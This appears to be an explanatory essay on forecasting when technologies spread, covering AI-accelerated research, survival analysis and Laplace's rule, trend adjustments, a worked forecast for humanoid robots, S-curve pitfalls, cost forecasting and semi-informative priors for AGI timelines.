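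The diminishing returns that Bloom and colleagues measured apply here. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so AI's contribution has to keep growing to hold the new pace. It may well do so, because better models also do better research, which is the feedback Kurzweil described. The field also has almost no adoption lag, since Anthropic's researchers can use a new model before anyone else. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, and Cotra writes that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

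METR measured how fast one company's models are improving, mostly on tasks with clear answers. It did not measure whether AI is speeding up research on batteries or drugs, or whether firms are adopting AI faster. Models seem to have advanced less on tasks where success is hard to check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, and that METR's staff considered none of the results useful.

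The effect on technology as a whole therefore depends on how much of that technology AI can improve. If AI models accounted for a tenth of all frontier progress and everything else continued as before, doubling their pace would raise the overall rate from g to 1.1g. If AI also doubled the pace of research in fields that make up half of the rest, the overall rate would be 1.55g. A lag that fell from 40 years to 10 over a century raised growth by less than this second case would.

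Users may not see all of the acceleration at first. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that adding Anthropic's recent internal models raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9. While companies hold back their best models, the public's lag behind the frontier can grow. If the frontier moved at 2g but the lag lengthened by three months every year, growth in use would be

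2g × (1 − 0.25) = 1.5g

and it would reach 2g only once the lag stopped growing.

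## Making a forecast from past durations

A forecaster can estimate when a new technology will be in common use from how long similar ones took. This involves deciding what to time, choosing a reference class, working out how durations in that class vary, and adjusting for what has changed since. The calculations are short, but each choice can move the answer by a decade or more.

### Deciding what to time

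Many forecasts are too vague to check. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, cites a 1964 forecast that a central data storage facility "with wide access" would be in use between 1971 and 1991. The internet made this come true, but the decade depends on whether "wide access" means thousands, millions or billions of people. A checkable forecast specifies a measure, a place and a level, such as use by a fifth of American households. The forecaster also has to count the years from an event that the older technologies went through, such as their first sale.

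Forecasters should choose the reference class by traits they can observe in advance, such as price, complexity and who the buyers are. Choosing "successful consumer electronics" assumes that the new product will succeed. A narrow class resembles the new technology more closely but contains fewer cases. If 30% of a given kind of technology finish within 15 years, a sample of 10 will typically be off by about 14 percentage points, and a sample of 40 by about 7. The traits that Greene and colleagues recorded explained less than a third of the variation in speed, so a broad class is often the better choice.

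Two public datasets help with this. The *Historical Adoption of Technologies (HATCH) Dataset* (2023) gives yearly levels of use for the world and individual countries. *Comprehensive national-level technology adoption dataset (1720-2022)* (Tankwa, 2025) covers 292 territories and lists when and where each technology was invented. Statisticians rarely track products that fail, so the forecaster has to find failures separately.

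### Counting technologies that haven't finished

Suppose a forecaster has data on ten technologies and wants to know how long they take to go from first sale to use by a fifth of potential users. Five reached that level, after 6, 11, 14, 21 and 28 years. The other five had not reached it when the data ended, 17, 19, 25, 30 and 40 years after their first sale. The five that reached it took 16 years on average, but this is another example of right truncation, because the average leaves out the other five, all of which had already taken more than 16 years.

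The Kaplan–Meier method, which medical researchers use to estimate survival times, counts each case for as long as anyone followed it. At each duration when a technology finished, the forecaster calculates the share of technologies still in the count that did not finish, then multiplies these shares together.

| Years since first sale | Technologies still in the count | Number that finish | Share that don't | Estimated share still unfinished |
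|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 10 | 1 | 9/10 | 90% |
| 11 | 9 | 1 | 8/9 | 80% |
| 14 | 8 | 1 | 7/8 | 70% |
| 21 | 5 | 1 | 4/5 | 56% |
| 28 | 3 | 1 | 2/3 | 37% |

The count drops from 8 to 5 between the third and fourth rows because one technology finished and the data on two others ran out. The estimated share still unfinished first falls below half at 28 years, which is the median. The median for the five that finished is 14 years.

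The method assumes that technologies whose data ran out had the same prospects as the ones that remained. That is reasonable for a product launched 17 years ago, but not for one that its maker withdrew after 17 years. A withdrawn product should stay in the count as a case that never finishes. If the makers had withdrawn the 17-year and 19-year products, the share still unfinished after 28 years would be 48% instead of 37%.

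### Laplace's rule, and what waiting tells us

For a deadline of 15 years, the forecaster doesn't need the Kaplan–Meier method, because the data cover at least 15 years for all ten technologies. Three of them finished in that time. The obvious estimate for a new technology is 30%, but ten cases are few. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace derived a correction by assuming that, before seeing any cases, every rate from 0 to 100% is equally likely. With s successes in n cases, the chance of success in the next case is

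(s + 1) / (n + 2) = (3 + 1) / (10 + 2) ≈ 33%

The correction matters most when successes are very rare or very common. If none of the ten had finished, the rule would give 8% instead of 0%.

Now suppose that the new technology has been on sale for 10 years and hasn't finished. One of the ten older technologies had finished by then, so it is no longer comparable. Of the other nine, two finished in the next five years, which gives

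(2 + 1) / (9 + 2) ≈ 27%

The chance of meeting the deadline has fallen from 33% to 27%. The size of the fall depends on when the older technologies finished, which a forecaster can't work out from a record of only "3 out of 10". If all three had finished in their first 10 years, the estimate would now be (0 + 1)/(7 + 2), or 11%. If all three had finished between years 10 and 15, it would still be 33%.

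### Adjusting for vintage

If technologies now spread faster, forecasts based on older cases may overestimate how long a new one will take. The simplest adjustment is to extend a past trend to the present. Fink and colleagues fitted several trend lines to their estimates of how long technologies take to reach a country, but the lines give very different estimates for a technology invented in 2026.

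| Data behind the line | Adoption lag for a 2026 invention (years) |
|---|---|
| All technologies, all countries | 7.9 |
| Advanced economies only | 9.7 |
| Developing economies only | 7.6 |
| Technologies invented before 1990 | 10.5 |
| Technologies invented since 1990 | 1.2 |

The 1.2-year figure comes from three generations of mobile network. If we extend the same line backwards, an invention from 1900 would have taken more than 1,600 years to reach the average country.

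The lines for advanced and developing economies cross at about 1980, so for any later invention they imply that poorer countries adopt first. This is a result of extending two straight lines, since lags in poorer countries started longer and fell faster. When Fink and colleagues fitted separate lines to the three mobile networks, richer countries were ahead again.

We can test the line for all technologies and countries on inventions whose lags Fink and colleagues have already estimated.

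| Technology | Year of invention | Lag from the line (years) | Estimated lag (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar power | 1954 | 17.5 | 56 |
| Kidney transplants | 1954 | 17.5 | 14 |
| Electric vehicles | 1973 | 14 | 37 |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 | 14 |
| Internet | 1983 | 13 | 6 |
| 4G | 2009 | 9.5 | 2 |

The estimated lags range from about a fifth of the line's value to more than three times it. With errors of that size, a forecast of 7.9 years for a 2026 invention could mean anything from 2 to 25 years. Some of the errors come from the choice of invention date, especially for solar power and electric vehicles, but a forecaster has to make the same choice for a new technology.

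This test is too easy, because these technologies helped to determine the line. A harder test is to fit the line only to inventions from before 1990 and use it to predict the later ones. That line predicts lags of 15 years for 2G, 13 for 3G and 12 for 4G, while the estimated lags are 8, 7 and 2. A forecaster relying on the long trend in 1990 would have expected mobile networks to arrive much more slowly than they did. Applying the mobile trend today to a technology that needs new factories could give a forecast that is too short.

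### When will humanoid robots be widespread?

Humanoid robots are shaped roughly like people so that they can work in places built for people. Waseda University in Japan completed a walking humanoid, WABOT-1, in 1973. The 13 technologies that Gross and colleagues studied took a median of 32 years to go from invention to widespread use. At that pace, humanoids would have been widespread by 2005. They were not, so either humanoids are taking unusually long to spread or WABOT-1 was too primitive to count as the invention.

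Counting from first sale avoids this problem. Digit, a humanoid robot made by the American company Agility Robotics, began paid work in a warehouse in Georgia in 2024. Gross and colleagues called a technology widespread at 20% of its peak use, but nobody knows what the peak will be for humanoids. A forecast can instead count humanoids as widespread once a fifth of large American factories and warehouses use at least one for routine work, which can be checked. The two definitions match if nearly all such sites eventually have one.

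The 13 technologies took a median of 18 years from first sale to widespread use. LCD televisions took at most 15 years and cars more than 40. A lognormal distribution (a bell curve on a logarithmic scale) with a median of 18 years and a standard deviation of 0.5 on that scale covers most of this range.

The typical technology in this class went on sale in roughly 1980, 44 years before Digit. In Wagenvoort's data, S-curves get about 1% steeper with each later starting year. Some of that trend probably comes from truncation, so a cautious forecaster might apply half of it:

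18 × e^(−0.005 × 44) ≈ 14.4 years

This puts widespread use in about 2038. The middle 80% of the distribution runs from 7.6 to 27 years, or from 2032 to 2051.

These dates assume that humanoids succeed, because every technology in the class did. If the chance of success is two in three, the chance of widespread use by 2038 is one in three. Two in three may be too high. By the IEA's count, only 20% of the energy technologies on sale in 2020 have since moved up a stage, and at that rate fewer than half would move up even one stage in 14 years.

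| Assumption changed | Median year of widespread use, if humanoids succeed |
|---|---|
| None | 2038 |
| Apply the full 1% trend | 2036 |
| Apply no trend | 2042 |
| Count from 2030, because today's robots are still trials | 2044 |
| Humanoids spread as slowly as cars | 2067 or later |

Going from 20% to 50% of these sites would take another 7 to 12 years, so half of them would have a humanoid between about 2046 and 2050. On a logistic curve, this step takes ln(4)/ln(81), or about 32%, of the growth duration. Greene and colleagues found median growth durations of 23 years for standardised technologies, 27 for those that firms adopt and 37 for complex ones.

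Forecasters can also use patents. *Beyond S-curves* (2022) describes a study that fitted S-curves to the number of patents on two-legged walking to forecast when that work would level off. But patents measure how much people are inventing, and companies can patent a great deal without selling many robots.

### Brooks's four time scales

Brooks offers a rule of thumb that needs no data. He gives a new research idea 10 to 20 years to become a solid laboratory demonstration, and sometimes much longer. Hype can then build within months, and he names humanoid robots as one of the two most hyped subjects today. Going from a well-engineered product to mass adoption typically takes 20 years or more for software, and longer for hardware. Reshaping the world economy takes over 50 years of continuous large-scale use.

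If we count from 2024, humanoids would be in mass use some time after 2044. They would reshape the economy after 2074 at the earliest, or after 2094 if the 50 years begin only with mass use.

Self-driving cars are Brooks's best example. In 1987 he heard a talk about one that had driven on a motorway near Munich. Waymo, the leading American operator, is now licensed to run about 4,000 vehicles in San Francisco, a tiny share of the city's cars. When a reader suggested that these cycles were getting shorter, Brooks called that the "this time is different mistake".

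Brooks's estimate of 20 years or more for hardware is close to the median of 18 years that Gross and colleagues found, although he defines the end point less precisely. His rule is least reliable for software that runs on devices people already own. Most working-age Americans were using generative AI within four years of ChatGPT's release, though few firms had reorganised around it. Fifty years is not a firm minimum either, because American factories were making large productivity gains from electricity in the 1920s, about 40 years after Edison began selling power. Brooks also chose his examples to make a point, so they can't show how often a technology moves faster than his rule predicts.

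### How technology forecasts have fared

In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published a list of 100 technical innovations that they considered very likely by 2000. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, reports that fewer than half were good and timely forecasts, but that about 80% of those on computers and communication were correct. The falling cost of computing may have helped by giving forecasters a steady trend to extend.

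A larger review, *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013), found no general tendency towards optimism, as forecasters overestimated the time to an event as often as they underestimated it. Of nine attributes tested, only the method and the time horizon had a significant effect on accuracy. Short-range forecasts were more accurate than long-range ones, and quantitative methods were more accurate than qualitative ones. Expert forecasts had the highest share of predicted events that happened. Fye and colleagues conclude that experts are best at predicting whether something will happen, while quantitative methods are best for predicting when.

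That conclusion suggests asking experts whether humanoids will succeed and using past durations to estimate when. But the forecasts may not have been equally difficult. People use quantitative methods where good data exist, and experts may have chosen to forecast events that were nearly certain. Muehlhauser raises this problem about such studies in general. Forecasters can be right very often by making only easy forecasts, and few studies compare their results with a simple baseline, such as extending the previous trend.

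Muehlhauser looked for evidence on forecasts of ten years or more, and commissioned a follow-up to the study by Fye and colleagues, but found it difficult to learn much. Few old forecasts came with probabilities, and often nobody had planned to check them. The psychologist Philip Tetlock's long study of political and economic experts avoided most of these faults. People often cite it as showing that accuracy falls to chance after five years. Muehlhauser found that the fall was smaller than he had assumed, but very few of the ten-year forecasts had reached their target dates when Tetlock published in 2005.

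### Fitting a curve too early

An S-curve fitted to a new technology's first few years of data predicts dates poorly because early growth depends very little on the ceiling, the share of households that will eventually have the product. On a logistic curve, the yearly growth rate is k × (1 − f/K), where f is the share that have the product now, K is the ceiling, and k is the growth rate when almost no one has it. When f is 2%, the growth rate is 0.98k if the ceiling is 100% and 0.96k if it is 50%. Ordinary errors in the data are large enough to hide this difference.

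In *Sigmoids behaving badly* (2021), Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues tested this with simulated data. They took five noisy points from the first half of a logistic curve with a ceiling of 1, estimated the ceiling, and repeated this 500 times. The average estimate was 0.88 when they had to estimate the growth rate as well, and 1.04 when they already knew it. These averages make the method look better than it is, because they began by treating every ceiling between 0 and 2 as equally likely, and the midpoint of that range is the right answer.

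Better data would not always help, because some S-shaped curves grow exactly exponentially until they reach half their ceiling. Figures from before that point contain no information about where growth will stop. Early sales of a real product can be similarly uninformative if the first buyers are enthusiasts who behave differently from everyone else.

Early fits also tend to put the ceiling too low. Sandberg and colleagues found that they usually place the midpoint of growth close to the present and the ceiling at about twice the current level. In 1956 the geologist M. King Hubbert used a related curve to predict that world oil production would peak between 1985 and 2000, but production kept rising. A paper from July 2020 forecast a worldwide total of 14 million COVID-19 infections, but within about a year there had been at least ten times as many. Sandberg and colleagues therefore suggest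 treating a ceiling estimated before the midpoint as a minimum.

Fitted growth curves become reliable only late in adoption, when less is left to forecast. *An Analytics Framework for Modeling Residential Photovoltaic Adoption and Decision Dynamics* (2026) argues that good estimates require data from after growth has peaked. In its example, there were 112,086 home solar installations by May 2024, and the estimated ceiling was only 6% higher. *Forecasting* (2020) describes a dispute over whether anyone can trust a ceiling estimated before the curve's midpoint, and notes that fitting programs often set it too low.

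Data from other technologies can help with a forecast. Wagenvoort and colleagues combined each technology's early data with the typical shape of 120 completed curves. Their forecasts, made from the point when a technology had reached 5% of its eventual use, were typically within a factor of two of its later level, even decades ahead. For a technology still growing at 20% a year, a factor of two corresponds to nearly four years of growth. But all 120 curves were complete, and a forecaster today can't be sure whether a technology is at 5% or 50% of its eventual use, or whether it will fail.

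### Solar power as a warning in both directions

*Beyond 2050* (2025) finds that the IEA's past scenarios consistently underestimated the growth of solar power. Scenarios show what would follow from certain assumptions and are not strictly forecasts, but planners who used them as forecasts expected far too little solar power.

Wagenvoort and colleagues' method gives a median forecast of about 85,000 terawatt-hours of solar power a year by 2050. That is similar to all the useful energy people consume today, and higher than the most aggressive scenarios from the IEA and the UN's climate panel. The method's 90% range runs from 18,000 to 290,000 terawatt-hours, a factor of 16.

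National figures suggest slower growth. Jakhmola, Jewell and colleagues report in *Rethinking S-curves for policy-driven energy technologies* that wind and solar power accelerate only briefly in most countries, until they supply about 3% of electricity. Growth then continues at a fairly steady 0.7 percentage points a year, with occasional bursts. At that speed, a country would take 67 years to go from 3% to 50%. For solar power, the middle half of countries ranged from 0.3 to 1.9 points a year, and at those rates the same rise would take between 157 and 25 years.

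In *Probabilistic projections of global wind and solar power growth* (2026), the same researchers used these patterns to forecast global growth. Their central projection for solar power is similar to the climate panel's scenarios for limiting warming to 2°C, whereas Wagenvoort and colleagues' median is well above them. Both teams tested their methods on past data, so good results in such tests aren't a reason to prefer either forecast. One team assumes that the worldwide S-curve will repeat, and the other that the experience of countries that adopted early will. In *Interpreting diffusion curves in sociotechnical transitions*, Tankwa (2026) advises treating S-curves as regularities in past data, not as laws that a technology must follow.

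### Forecasting costs instead

A technology's cost can be easier to forecast than its use, because cost has no unknown ceiling. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, examined 53 technologies whose costs had fallen. They assumed that each cost falls by a steady percentage every year, apart from random shocks that carry over into later years. To test this, they repeatedly took six years of data, forecast costs up to 20 years ahead and compared the forecasts with actual costs. This gave them 6,391 forecasts, enough to measure how errors grew as they looked further ahead.

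In the simplest version of their model, with m yearly changes in the data and a forecast τ years ahead,

typical squared error ∝ τ + τ²/m

The first term comes from new shocks. The second comes from misjudging the trend, and it matters more for distant forecasts or short records. 

When the trend is estimated from five yearly changes, the squared error of a ten-year forecast is 15 times that of a two-year forecast with a perfectly known trend, because (10 + 100/5)/2 = 15. Using 33 yearly changes instead of five cuts the typical error of the ten-year forecast by about a third.

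The price of solar panels fell about 10% a year from 1980 to 2013, when it reached $0.82 per watt. Extending that trend gives about $0.15 in 2030, in 2013 dollars. Farmer and Lafond estimated about a 5% chance that panels would cost as much in 2030 as in 2013. In their model, a price falling 10% a year has an even chance of having halved after seven years, but only about an 84% chance after 17. Even with a steady trend and 33 years of data, the date when a technology becomes cheap enough is uncertain by a decade.

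The tests probably make costs look more predictable than they are. Farmer and Lafond used the full record to identify and leave out 13 technologies whose costs had not clearly fallen, including nuclear power. A forecaster in 1970 could not have known that nuclear power would be one of them. For several decades, experts' forecasts of its cost in the United States were too low by a factor of about three.

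### When to leave the base rate

Some technologies have no obvious reference class. In *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* (2021), Tom Davidson, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, proposed a way to forecast artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially any mental work a person can. He treats each year of research as a trial with the same unknown chance of success. If f is the chance one would have given the first year, and n years have passed without success, then

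chance of success next year = 1 / (1/f + n)

Laplace's rule is the special case in which f is one half. That would be absurd for AGI, because it implies an even chance of success in 1956, the field's first year. Davidson chose f by looking at several loose reference classes, such as ambitious technologies that a serious research field is trying to build. He settled on about 1 in 300, within a range from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100.

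If AGI had not arrived after 70 years, the chance of it arriving in the following ten would be

10 / (300 + 70 + 9) ≈ 2.6%

With f at 1 in 100, it would be 5.6%. Davidson also counted trials by the growth of research effort and computing power instead of by years. Both have grown quickly, so this gives more trials per year. Combining these approaches, he put the chance of AGI by 2036 at about 8%.

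By design, the method leaves out how capable AI has become, which is why Davidson calls it semi-informative. It gives a starting point that a forecaster then has to update. By late 2026 that update should be large, given the capabilities of AI agents and METR's evidence that AI is speeding up AI research.

Critics of base rates argue that no past class fits a technology that can do research, because every past duration includes the time human researchers took. If AI can do that work, past durations describe a process that no longer applies. Brooks replies that people in every earlier case also believed their own time was different. That is a good reason to demand evidence, but it doesn't rule out a real difference.

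A forecaster can take both views seriously by asking which part of a duration the new technology would shorten. Suppose that half of the 14.4 years for humanoid robots is engineering, and that AI makes this half three times as fast:

7.2 / 3 + 7.2 = 9.6 years

Widespread use would then come in about 2034 instead of 2038. If the engineering took no time, it would come in 2031. For it to come even sooner, AI would also have to speed up building factories, proving that the robots are safe and persuading firms to rearrange their work. The base rate remains useful for those steps until there is evidence that they have become faster.
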